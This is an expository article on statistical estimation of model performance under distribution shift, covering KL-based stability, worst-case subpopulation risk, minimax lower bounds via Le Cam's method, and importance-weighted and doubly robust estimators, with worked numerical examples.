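# Estimating model performance under distribution shift: estimands and minimax rates

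## Test data, shifted populations and the meaning of a minimax rate

Distribution shift occurs when people use a model on a population that differs from the one that supplied its test data. It is common. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that learns from users in the United States and then serves countries where preferences differ. Performance often falls in such cases, and a good score on the original test data does not rule this out. Statisticians who study the problem ask which number should describe performance on the new population, and how accurately they can estimate it from a limited set of test cases.

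### An evaluation as an estimation problem

A tester runs a trained model that no longer changes on n cases and records a loss R for each one. In the simplest setting, R is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, but it can also be a sum of money or a squared distance. The cases are independent draws from a source distribution P. Users apply the model to cases from a target distribution Q, which may differ from P.

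An estimand is the population quantity that an evaluation is meant to measure, such as the average loss over all of P, written E_P[R]. An estimator is a rule, such as averaging, that turns the n recorded losses into a number, and that number, say 0.10, is the estimate. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts this vocabulary from international guidelines for clinical trials. In this scheme an estimand has four parts: a population, a way of acquiring and handling the data, a metric, and a method of aggregation.

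The population belongs on that list because changing it can change which model is more accurate. Binette and Reiter report results for two language models on a benchmark that tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded on 80% and 45%. In a population made up of only these two kinds of question, Llama 2 has the higher average if hard questions make up less than about 47% of the cases, and Mistral does if they make up more. Comparing the models' overall accuracy therefore requires specifying the mix of easy and hard questions.

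### Comparing two populations

The likelihood ratio w records how much more common a case is under Q than under P. Suppose that 80% of cases under P come from group A and 20% from group B, while under Q each group supplies half. Then w is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B. Suppose also that the model errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, in both populations. Its error rate under P is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. Under Q it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175. Weighting each case from P by w gives the same result, because in general

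E_Q[R] = E_P[wR],

provided that P produces every kind of case that Q does.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence condenses the whole difference between Q and P into one number, the average of log w over cases from Q:

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log w].

In the example, with natural logarithms, this is 0.5 × log 0.625 + 0.5 × log 2.5, or about 0.223. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, since swapping P and Q gives about 0.193. It is infinite whenever Q contains cases that P never produces, so adding even 1% of a new group C to Q would make it infinite. Stability is the smallest shift, measured by KL divergence, that pushes the expected loss past a chosen limit.

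### Covariate, label and concept shift

In most prediction tasks, a case consists of an input X and a correct label Y, and researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested only on cartoons, where a cat is still labeled as a cat.

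Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza during an epidemic than in summer, but the symptoms of influenza are the same.

Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists sudden changes in the economy or in loan policy as common causes. An applicant with the same income and debts may then be more or less likely to repay than before.

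The first two definitions state what remains fixed, which gives statisticians a basis for calculation. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives this as the reason for the large literature on both. Concept shift provides no such basis. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same and the label probabilities swap. If every label flips, a model's error rate goes from 0.10 to 0.90. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind.

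In the cartoon example, if the test set contains no cartoons, the KL divergence is infinite and no weighting of photographs will produce a cartoon. Nor can anyone compare how cartoons are labelled before and after the shift, because there were none before it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when source and target cover different inputs. The two-group example avoids this problem because it is a subpopulation shift, in which both groups occur under P and only their proportions change.

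### Rates of convergence and minimax risk

An estimate from a finite sample almost always differs from the estimand. For a model with a true error rate of 0.10, the loss on one case has a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.3, and the average over n cases has a standard error of 0.3/√n. The standard error is 0.01 at 900 cases and 0.005 at 3,600, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

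A rate of convergence describes this dependence on n and leaves out the constant in front, here 0.3. The rate of the sample average is n^(−1/2). An estimator with the slower rate n^(−1/4) would need sixteen times as many cases to halve its error, a serious difference when each case takes an expert an hour.

Knowing the rate of one estimator leaves open whether a better one exists. It does not help to ask for the best estimator on one particular distribution, since a rule that ignores the data and always returns 0.10 is perfect whenever the truth happens to be 0.10. Statisticians therefore judge each estimator by the distribution on which it does worst, and then look for the estimator whose worst case is mildest. In the general form that Oechtering sets out in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, with absolute error as the measure, the minimax risk of an estimand θ(P) is

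inf over estimators θ̂ of [ sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P |θ̂ − θ(P)| ],

where 𝒫 is a class of distributions fixed in advance. "Inf" and "sup" can be read as the smallest and largest values. The rate at which this quantity shrinks as n grows is the minimax rate.

A minimax rate has to be stated together with the class 𝒫 of distributions it covers. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the minimax risk is zero, because an estimator can ignore the data and always return the correct value for that distribution. The risk is infinite if 𝒫 contains every distribution of an unbounded loss. For example, a loss of ten million on one case in a million adds 10 to the average loss, yet a sample of 1,000 cases will almost certainly miss it, and that loss can be made arbitrarily large. Useful results need a class between these extremes, such as one that restricts losses to between 0 and 1 or limits how heavy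 the tail of the loss may be.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, explicitly warn against confusing the worst case in this definition with a worst-case shift. The worst case here is taken over 𝒫, the class of candidates for the distribution that generated the test data. The shifted distributions Q enter, if at all, through the definition of the estimand. One can therefore study the minimax risk of estimating plain accuracy, with no shift, or a worst-case loss over many Q.

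Showing that a rate is achievable requires only one estimator that achieves it. A lower bound is harder to prove because it is a statement about "all estimators", as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) puts it. This includes every function of the n results, even methods nobody has invented yet. Beating the bound requires changing the problem, for example by using additional data or adding an assumption that shrinks the class.

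### Le Cam's two-point method

The simplest way to prove such a bound is Le Cam's method, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) summarises the idea as finding two values of the estimand that are far apart but generate data that look nearly the same. Accuracy without shift is a good first case.

Suppose a tester receives n graded results from one of two models. Model A's true error rate is 0.10 and model B's is 0.10 + δ. The tester knows both rates but not which model produced the results.

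The first step turns estimation into a guessing problem. If an estimator always came within δ/2 of the true error rate, the tester could identify the model by checking which of the two rates was closer to the estimate. So if no procedure can identify the model reliably, no estimator can be that accurate.

The second step finds the best possible guess. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the tester minimises the sum of the two error probabilities (naming B when the truth is A, and the reverse) by choosing whichever model makes the observed results more probable. That minimum sum equals 1 − TV. Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any one event. At least one of the two error probabilities must be half the sum or more, which gives the inequality that *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) states as Le Cam's:

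worst error probability ≥ ½(1 − TV).

If the two models generate identical data, TV is 0 and the tester can do no better than toss a coin.

Total variation is awkward to compute for n cases together, so the third step replaces it with KL divergence, which simply adds up over independent cases. For a single case the divergence between the two models is

(0.10 + δ) log[(0.10 + δ)/0.10] + (0.90 − δ) log[(0.90 − δ)/0.90].

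For small δ, the divergence for one case is close to δ²/0.18. This comes from the classical approximation of the divergence as half the Fisher information times δ², which *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also uses. The Fisher information here is 1/(0.10 × 0.90). For n cases the divergence is about nδ²/0.18. Pinsker's inequality, in the version that Scarlett gives in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, bounds TV by the square root of half the divergence, so TV is at most about δ√n/0.6.

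Setting δ = 0.3/√n makes TV at most one half, so every test is wrong with probability at least 1/4 on at least one of the two models. Every estimator therefore misses the true error rate by at least δ/2 = 0.15/√n with probability at least 1/4 on at least one of them. With 900 cases, δ is 0.01, so no test can reliably distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 11%.

The table gives the bound alongside a normal approximation of how many cases would be enough for the best test. This test amounts to counting errors and comparing the count with a cut-off.

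| Gap δ between the models | Cases at which every test still errs at least 25% of the time on one model | Cases at which the best test errs about 5% of the time on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36 | 470 |
| 0.02 | 225 | 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 10,200 |
| 0.005 | 3,600 | 39,800 |

The columns differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they are based on different levels of reliability and partly because the inequalities are loose. In both columns, halving the gap takes about four times as many cases.

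No estimator can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than a constant over √n. The sample average achieves that rate, since its expected error is at most 0.5/√n whatever the true error rate. The minimax rate for estimating accuracy without shift is therefore n^(−1/2). This is called the parametric rate because it is the usual rate for estimating models with a fixed, finite number of parameters.

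The result still depends on the class, which has to include ordinary error rates such as 0.10. The problem is easier when error rates are near zero. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) considers two distributions, one where an event has probability 0 and one where it has probability ε. The number of cases needed to tell them apart grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², because a single error is enough to rule out a perfect model. A model with an error rate of 1% will make at least one error in 300 cases about 95% of the time, whereas separating 10% from 11% with similar confidence takes about 10,000 cases.

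### What a confidence interval covers

If a model makes 90 errors on 900 test cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. If the tester drew many fresh samples of 900 from P, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain E_P[R]. The interval accounts for sampling error from P, but not for the difference between P and Q. In the two-group example, the error rate under Q was 0.175, well outside the interval. More data from P would not help, because the interval would just shrink around the error rate under P, to roughly 0.098 to 0.102 with 90,000 cases.

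Even without a shift, evaluators have to specify which population a confidence interval refers to. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Neither interval applies to users who ask different kinds of questions.

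Sampling error can be hard to see when a few rare cases account for most of the loss. Binette and Reiter repeatedly drew 2,000 of California's 20,640 census block groups and trained a linear model and a decision tree on each sample to predict house prices. They compared the two by cross-validation, which tests a model on cases held out from its training. On average the tree was far better, with a typical error of about $74,000 against $200,000 for the linear model. Yet in 75.3% of the draws, cross-validation picked the model with the larger error over all the block groups. The linear model made absurd predictions, some in the negative millions, for a few unusual block groups missing from the sample. Binette and Reiter conclude that an interval computed from the sample alone is unsuitable here, because the sample lacks the information about those block groups.

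When the population does shift, two models that were equally accurate can start to perform differently. Namkoong and colleagues trained two standard classifiers on data from 2015 to predict whether a person uses healthcare services. The classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on fresh data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in the following years. A larger test sample from 2015 would have narrowed the intervals around the two nearly equal accuracies without revealing that they would later diverge.

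## Three quantities that describe performance under shift

When two models are equally accurate on the test data, a tester who expects a shift needs another quantity to choose between them. A tester who knows the target distribution Q can compare the models' expected losses on Q. A tester who doesn't know Q can limit how far it may lie from P and find the highest expected loss within that limit (worst-case loss), or set a limit on the loss and find the smallest shift that reaches it (stability). Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods similarly, by whether the tester has labelled target cases, only unlabelled ones, or none. Worst-case loss and stability are meant for testers with no target data.

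### Two models and ten groups

Suppose P consists of ten groups of equal size. Model A errs on 10% of cases in every group. Model B errs on 5% of cases in eight groups and on 25% in the other two. B's average error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09, one percentage point lower than A's, so B does better on an ordinary test.

Suppose also that the sizes of the groups can change but nothing within a group can. Group membership is then the core attribute Z, the variable whose distribution may shift. The conditional risk μ(Z) is the model's expected loss given Z. It is 0.10 everywhere for A, and either 0.05 or 0.25 for B. The expected loss under a shift is the average of μ(Z) over the new group sizes:

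E_Q[R] = E_Q[μ(Z)].

If B's two hard groups together make up a share q of the target population, B's error rate on that population is 0.05 + 0.20q, while A's is 0.10 for any q.

**Expected loss on a named target.** A tester who knows that q will be 0.40 can calculate that B will err on 13% of cases and A on 10%. The models tie at q = 0.25, so the hard groups need to grow by only a quarter before A becomes the better choice.

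**Worst-case loss over shifts of a fixed size.** If the tester does not know q but will assume that Q lies within a KL divergence ρ of P, the estimand is

V(ρ) = sup { E_Q[R] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

The tester can also limit the shift by the size of a subpopulation, as Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do. They consider every Q that could be a component of P with share at least α, meaning that P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α and some other distribution Q′. The worst-case subpopulation risk W_α is the highest average of μ(Z) over all such Q. On the worst 20% of the population, B's error rate is 25%, because the two hard groups fill that share exactly. A's is still 10%. A larger subpopulation has to include some of B's easy cases, so for α between 0.2 and 1 the worst-case risk for B is

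W_α = 0.05 + 0.04/α.

**Smallest shift that reaches a fixed loss.** Here the tester sets a threshold y for the loss, and the estimand is the stability defined by Namkoong and colleagues:

I_y = inf { D(Q‖P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }.

Take a threshold of 15%. No change in group sizes can move A's error rate from 10%, so its stability is infinite. B reaches 15% when 0.05 + 0.20q = 0.15, which gives q = 0.5. The smallest divergence that achieves this keeps the two hard groups equal in size, and likewise the eight easy ones, because unequal sizes would add divergence without adding errors. B's stability is therefore

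I_0.15 = 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223.

Keeping only a fraction p of a population produces a KL divergence of log(1/p), so exp(−KL) recovers p. For B, the divergence is 0.223 and exp(−0.223) = 0.80, so the shift that makes B fail is as large, in KL terms, as one that discards a fifth of the population.

Li and colleagues define a threshold version of W_α, the certificate α*, as the smallest share at which W_α is still acceptable. For B, W_α equals 0.15 at α = 0.40, so every subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of P has an error rate of 15% or less. For A, the certificate is 0 because subpopulations of every size have acceptable error rates.

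### Worst-case loss and stability as inverse functions

The table shows B's error rate as its hard groups grow. Each row gives the highest error rate that any shift with that row's KL divergence can produce.

| Share of hard groups under Q | B's error rate | KL divergence | exp(−KL) | Largest likelihood ratio | Share α at which W_α equals this error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no shift) | 9% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
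| 25% | 10% | 0.007 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 13% | 0.105 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.223 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 20% | 0.701 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 25% | 1.609 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.20 |

V(ρ) gives the error rate for a divergence ρ, and I_y gives the divergence for an error rate y. The two are inverse functions. If V(ρ) is at least y, then some shift of size ρ or less reaches the loss y, so I_y is at most ρ. The converse also holds if a worst shift exists, as it does with finitely many groups.

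Both functions are strictly increasing between the average loss and the highest conditional risk. If a shift Q reaches some loss in that range, mixing a little of P into Q lowers the loss slightly. It also lowers the divergence, because KL divergence is convex and equals zero at P. Reaching a lower loss therefore takes a strictly smaller shift. The two functions are inverses only within this range. No shift takes B above 25%, so V stays at 0.25 for every divergence beyond 1.609, and I_y is infinite for every threshold above 0.25.

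For a single divergence, the full curve of worst-case losses and the full curve of stabilities contain the same information. If a tester reports only one point, the choice of point can determine which model looks better, because the curves of two models can cross. B has the lower worst-case error when the permitted divergence is below about 0.007. B is also more stable at an error threshold of 9.5%, because A exceeds that threshold even without a shift.

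### The certificate as stability under another divergence

The certificate α* is also the size of a smallest shift, but with size measured by the largest likelihood ratio instead of KL. If Q is a component of P with share α, then αQ never exceeds P, so no kind of case can be more than 1/α times as common under Q as under P. Conversely, if the likelihood ratio w never exceeds 1/α, then P − αQ is never negative and can be the rest of the population. Subpopulations with share at least α are therefore exactly the distributions whose largest likelihood ratio is at most 1/α.

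Therefore, 1/α* is the largest likelihood ratio needed to reach the threshold. For B it is 1/0.40 = 2.5, the factor by which the hard groups have to grow. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, make the same connection for worst-case risk using the divergence D_∞, the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Under D_∞, W_α is the worst case over a ball of radius log(1/α), and B's stability is log 2.5, or about 0.916.

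KL divergence and D_∞ are both Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 gives KL, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that the worst-subpopulation loss appears in the limit as the order goes to infinity. Since KL is the average of log w under Q and D_∞ is its maximum, KL is never larger than D_∞. That is why exp(−KL) for B (0.80) is higher than α* (0.40).

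The choice between these divergences can change which model looks more robust. Suppose that a model C errs on 43% of cases in one group and on 3% in the other nine, for an average of 7%. Its average error reaches 15% when the hard group triples from 10% to 30% of the population. C's certificate is 1/3, which is better than B's 0.40, but its KL stability is only 0.154, which is worse than B's 0.223. C's hard cases can grow by a larger factor than B's, but they make up a smaller part of the population, and KL divergence also depends on their share.

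### Fixing the size of the shift or the tolerable loss

Namkoong and colleagues argue for fixing the loss. Engineers and analysts can usually say what financial loss or error rate would be unacceptable, based on past data and knowledge of the field, but few people have a comparable sense of what a KL divergence of 0.5 means.

The experiments in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) used a radius of 0.5 for both the KL divergence and the Pearson divergence, which is the average of (w − 1)² under P. Applied to model B, this radius gives a worst-case error rate of 18.2% with the KL divergence and 14.7% with the Pearson divergence. At a threshold of 15%, B would therefore fail with KL and pass with Pearson at the same radius.

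Namkoong and colleagues support their approach by comparing it with sensitivity analysis in causal inference, which calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a finding. For example, researchers found the link between smoking and lung cancer credible because an unrecorded cause, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain it. Stability is meant to support the same kind of argument about a model.

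However, that argument depended on researchers being able to recognise an unrealistic amount of confounding. Before approving B for use, a tester who learns that it breaks at a divergence of 0.223 must likewise decide whether a shift that large could happen. Fixing the loss postpones this judgement and may make it easier, because the tester can then ask whether the two hard groups could grow from a fifth of users to half. A tester who only has to rank A and B at the 15% threshold doesn't need to make this judgement.

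Fixing the size makes more sense when the size follows from an obligation to particular people. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. If the model has to work for patients aged 50 or over of every race, the tester can set α to the share of the smallest such group, which was 5% in their data. The guarantee then covers every subpopulation of that size, including ones nobody named. When there is no obvious choice of α, they recommend the certificate.

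The choice of threshold can also be arbitrary. When Namkoong and colleagues compared the two healthcare classifiers from 2015 with a third, they set the threshold at 44%, about three times the test error of the most accurate one. They repeated the comparison at thresholds from 28% to 50%, and the same classifier was the least stable each time. Plotting the whole curve takes little extra work and shows whether a ranking depends on the threshold.

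### When each answer is simply right or wrong

In the ten-group example, a shift can change the sizes of groups but cannot pick out individual cases within them. Suppose instead that the tester records a loss of 0 or 1 for each case and allows any reweighting at all, so that Z is the entire case, both input and label. The worst subpopulation now consists of errors first, with correct answers added only if there are not enough errors to fill it. For a model with error rate e, Zhai and colleagues prove that

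W_α = min(1, e/α).

On the worst 20% of cases, A's error rate is 0.10/0.20 = 50% and B's is 45%. On the worst 5%, both models err on every case. The certificate at threshold y is e/y, where e is the model's overall error rate. At y = 0.15, it is 0.67 for A and 0.60 for B.

KL stability has the same problem. The smallest shift that reaches an error rate y multiplies the weight of every error by y/e and the weight of every correct answer by (1 − y)/(1 − e), which gives

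I_y = y log(y/e) + (1 − y) log[(1 − y)/(1 − e)].

The formula depends on the model only through its error rate e, and for a fixed threshold above e, a lower error rate always means a higher stability. At a threshold of 15%, the stability is 0.012 for A and 0.019 for B. B looks more robust than A because its average error is lower, which is the opposite of the result for the ten groups. Neither number depends on B's errors being concentrated in two groups.

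Using another divergence does not help. Hu and colleagues prove that, with this loss, the worst-case risk over any f-divergence ball (KL and Pearson are both f-divergences) ranks models by their ordinary error rate, except that models tie once the worst case reaches 100%. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to quantiles, exponential averages and several other measures of risk. These results hold because a loss that can only be 0 or 1 has a distribution fixed entirely by e. For any function f, the average of f(R) is (1 − e)f(0) + e f(1), so models with the same error rate get the same score. Some criteria are even less informative than accuracy. The variance of the loss, for instance, is e(1 − e), which is the same for error rates of 5% and 95%.

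The proofs apply to deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues show that the result can fail for a randomized model. They take five classifiers, each 90% accurate, chosen so that at least four are right on every case. The combined model picks one of the five at random for each prediction. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but its expected error on the worst 10% of cases is 20%, compared with 100% for a deterministic classifier of the same accuracy. No case has an expected loss above 0.2, so an adversarial reweighting cannot concentrate on cases the model is certain to get wrong.

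### The choice of core attributes

Conditional risk works in a similar way, because averaging over the cases that share a value of Z turns losses of 0 and 1 into rates in between. Hu and colleagues trace the degeneracy partly to the freedom to weight each case separately, and they remove that freedom by letting only the proportions of user-chosen groups change. Under the Pearson divergence and for moderate radii δ, the worst case then takes a simple form:

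worst-case risk = average risk + √δ × (standard deviation of risk across groups).

The standard deviation is 0 for A and 0.08 for B. Two models with the same accuracy can now receive different scores, depending on how unevenly their errors are spread over the groups.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern on real data when they used the class labels as groups. On the benchmark dataset *adult*, ordinary training produced a classifier with an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in class proportions within a KL radius of 0.5. A classifier trained against such changes had a higher ordinary error rate (18.7%) but a worst-case rate of only 19.1%.

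The information beyond accuracy therefore comes from the choice of Z, and a poor choice can lose it. If Z is too coarse, it averages away the differences between groups. For example, if a tester merges the ten groups into two halves with one of B's hard groups in each, B's conditional risk is 9% in both halves, and B appears immune to shift. At the other extreme, a Z that determines whether the model is right brings back the formula min(1, e/α). This can happen even when Z leaves out the label, because when each input has only one correct label, the input alone determines whether a deterministic model errs.

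Between these extremes, adding attributes to Z never improves the worst case, because it permits more shifts. Li and colleagues found that models that classify land use in satellite images had much higher worst-case losses when Z contained the correct category along with the image's metadata, such as its region and year. The higher figure is relevant to a user who expects the mix of land uses to change, but too pessimistic for one who expects it to stay the same.

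Stability can depend heavily on the choice of Z, as the three healthcare classifiers show. Namkoong and colleagues chose ten variables, including health status, employment and the number of home visits by health professionals, and computed stability from each model's estimated error rate given those variables. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula for unrestricted shifts, using the same test errors and 44% threshold.

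| Classifier | Test error | Stability when only the ten variables shift | Stability when any reweighting is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.240 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.234 |

With unrestricted shifts, LightGBM is marginally the most stable model because its test error is marginally the lowest. With shifts in the ten variables only, it is the least stable. The second ranking partly fits what happened after 2015, when the models' accuracies diverged because LightGBM's declined. Namkoong and colleagues found that LightGBM relied heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution had changed a great deal. But logistic regression and the random forest performed about equally well in those years, despite stabilities of 0.965 and 0.709. Namkoong and colleagues infer from this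 that even shifts limited to the ten variables may be too pessimistic for such fine comparisons.

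## Performance on a known target population when only the inputs have shifted

If the two hard groups make up half of the target population, model B will err on 15% of cases there. This figure assumes that B's error rates of 5% and 25% are known. A tester usually has to estimate them from graded cases, which often come from P because labelling new cases from Q is slow or expensive. Suppose the tester has 2,000 graded cases from P, about 400 from the hard groups and 1,600 from the easy ones. The average loss on these cases estimates B's 9% error rate under P with a standard error of 0.0064. The tester can also use the same cases to estimate the 15%, but less precisely.

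### When labels from the source are enough

Labels from the source population P can be used to estimate performance on the target population Q if two conditions hold. The first is covariate shift, meaning that labels relate to inputs in the same way under P and Q. The second is overlap, meaning that P can produce every input that occurs under Q. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2023) includes both in a more general condition that also covers label shift and allows several source populations. There, the relationship between labels and inputs has to match only at inputs that occur under Q, so the source can also contain cases that the target lacks.

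Together, the conditions give

E_Q[R] = E_Q[μ(X)] = E_P[w(X)μ(X)] = E_P[w(X)R].

The first expression involves unobserved losses on Q. Because the distribution of labels given inputs has not changed, the conditional risk μ is the same function under both distributions, so we can estimate it from source data. Overlap keeps the likelihood ratio w finite, so we can rewrite the average over Q as a weighted average over P. The last expression contains only source losses and weights.

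The tester can replace the full input X with a coarser attribute such as group membership, as in the running example. This works only if the error rate within each group stays the same. That condition can fail even under covariate shift, for instance if difficult cases become more common within the easy groups.

Without overlap, more source data cannot help, as in the earlier example of a test set without cartoons. Even a partial lack of overlap limits precision. If 5% of the target cases come from an eleventh group that P never produces, and B is wrong on 15% of the rest, its error rate on the target lies between 14.25% and 19.25%, and no amount of source data narrows that range.

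### Importance weighting

The simplest estimator replaces the expectation in E_P[wR] with a sample average:

weighted estimate = (1/n) Σ w(X_i) R_i.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. In the example, w is 2.5 for the hard groups and 0.625 for the easy ones. Suppose B errs on 100 of the 400 hard cases and 80 of the 1,600 easy ones. Its plain average error is 180/2,000 = 0.09, and its weighted average error is (2.5 × 100 + 0.625 × 80)/2,000 = 0.15.

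With known weights the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. Its variance for a single case is

E_P[w²R²] − (E_Q[R])² = 0.328 − 0.0225 ≈ 0.306,

so the standard error with 2,000 cases is √(0.306/2,000) ≈ 0.0124, nearly twice that of the source average. Part of the increase has nothing to do with weighting. An error rate of 15% is harder to estimate than one of 9%, and 2,000 labelled cases drawn directly from Q would give a standard error of 0.0080. The rest comes from relying on 400 cases to represent half of the target population.

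### Effective sample size

A common summary of this loss of precision is the effective sample size,

n_eff = n / E_P[w²].

The mean squared weight in the example is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.5625, so the 2,000 source cases have an effective sample size of 1,280. The mean squared weight equals one plus the Pearson divergence, so the effective sample size also measures how far Q lies from P. If the whole target population came from the hard groups, the weights would be 5 and 0, the mean squared weight would be 5, and the effective sample size would be 400, which is the number of hard cases in the sample.

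The formula depends only on the inputs, so a tester can compute it before grading anything, but it can be too optimistic. An independent sample of 1,280 target cases would give a standard error of 0.0100. The weighted estimate's standard error is 0.0124, equivalent to that of about 830 target cases. The gap arises because the formula assumes the loss is unrelated to the weight, while B's losses vary most in the hard groups, where the weights are largest.

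A more serious problem arises when testers replace E_P[w²] with its sample average. Suppose 5% of the target comes from a group that makes up one in 10,000 cases under P. Each case from that group has a weight of 500, the true mean squared weight is about 26, and 2,000 source cases have an effective sample size of only 77. But about 82% of samples of that size contain no case from the group. Every weight in such a sample is about 0.95, so the sample appears to have lost no precision. The average weight is a small clue, since it is 0.95 when it should be 1.

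### Regression and the doubly robust estimator

A tester can also estimate μ from the source and average the fitted function μ̂ over the target. With groups, this means computing B's error rate in each one and combining the rates in the target's proportions. Here the regression estimate is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15, with a standard error of

√(0.5² × 0.1875/400 + 0.5² × 0.0475/1,600) ≈ 0.0112,

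where 0.1875 and 0.0475 are the variances of the loss within the hard and easy groups.

The regression estimate is slightly more precise than the weighted estimate because it does not depend on how many hard cases the sample happens to contain. If the sample contained 420 hard cases instead of 400, with the same error rates in each group, the weighted estimate would rise to 0.156 while the regression estimate stayed at 0.15. This advantage depends on a good fit, which is easy to get with ten groups of 200 cases each. With images or long texts, nearly every input is unique, so the regression has to estimate the loss at one input from the losses at others.

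The doubly robust estimator uses both fitted parts. It starts with the regression estimate and adds a weighted average of the amounts by which the fitted function misses the source losses:

doubly robust estimate = E_Q[μ̂(X)] + (1/n) Σ ŵ(X_i)(R_i − μ̂(X_i)).

To see why this helps, treat μ̂ and ŵ as fixed functions, fitted on separate data. The correction then has expectation E_P[ŵ(μ − μ̂)]. What it ought to add is E_Q[μ − μ̂] = E_P[w(μ − μ̂)]. The bias is the difference:

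bias = E_P[(ŵ − w)(μ − μ̂)].

The bias depends on the product of the errors in the two functions, so it is zero if either function is exactly right.

The table shows this for model B in a very large sample. The wrong weights of 2 and 0.75 would be correct if the hard groups made up 40% of the target. The tester still averages μ̂ over actual target inputs, half of which are hard.

| Weights used (hard, easy) | Fitted error rates (hard, easy) | Importance weighting | Regression | Doubly robust |
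|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 0.625 (correct) | 25%, 5% (correct) | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2, 0.75 | 25%, 5% (correct) | 0.130 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2.5, 0.625 (correct) | 9%, 9% | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| 2, 0.75 | 21%, 6% | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| 2, 0.75 | 9%, 9% | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.130 |

With moderate errors in both the weights and the fitted error rates, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.005, compared with 0.020 for weighting and 0.015 for regression. When the fitted error rates ignore the groups, the doubly robust estimate does no better than weighting. Large errors in the weights are especially harmful. If ŵ is too high by 10 in some region, an error of 0.05 in the fitted risk there contributes 0.5 times the region's share of P to the bias.

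Qiu and colleagues extend the idea to cases that arrive in several pieces, such as a patient's age, then test results, then a diagnosis. Different hospitals may match the target population in different links of this chain. Each link has its own pair of fitted functions, and the estimate converges to the true risk if at least one function in every pair converges to the truth. This example has two links, so any of four combinations of correct functions is sufficient. The method requires fitting the conditional risks in sequence, from the last piece back to the first. Fitting each one directly to the losses can lose this protection, because an error in one function may then affect two links.

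### Rates when the weights are unknown

Assuming known weights is realistic when the tester designed the sample, for example by taking extra cases from rare groups. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds K, the standard error of importance weighting is at most √(K/n), since E_P[w²] equals the average of w over Q, which is at most K. The estimate therefore converges at the parametric rate without any assumption about the shape of μ.

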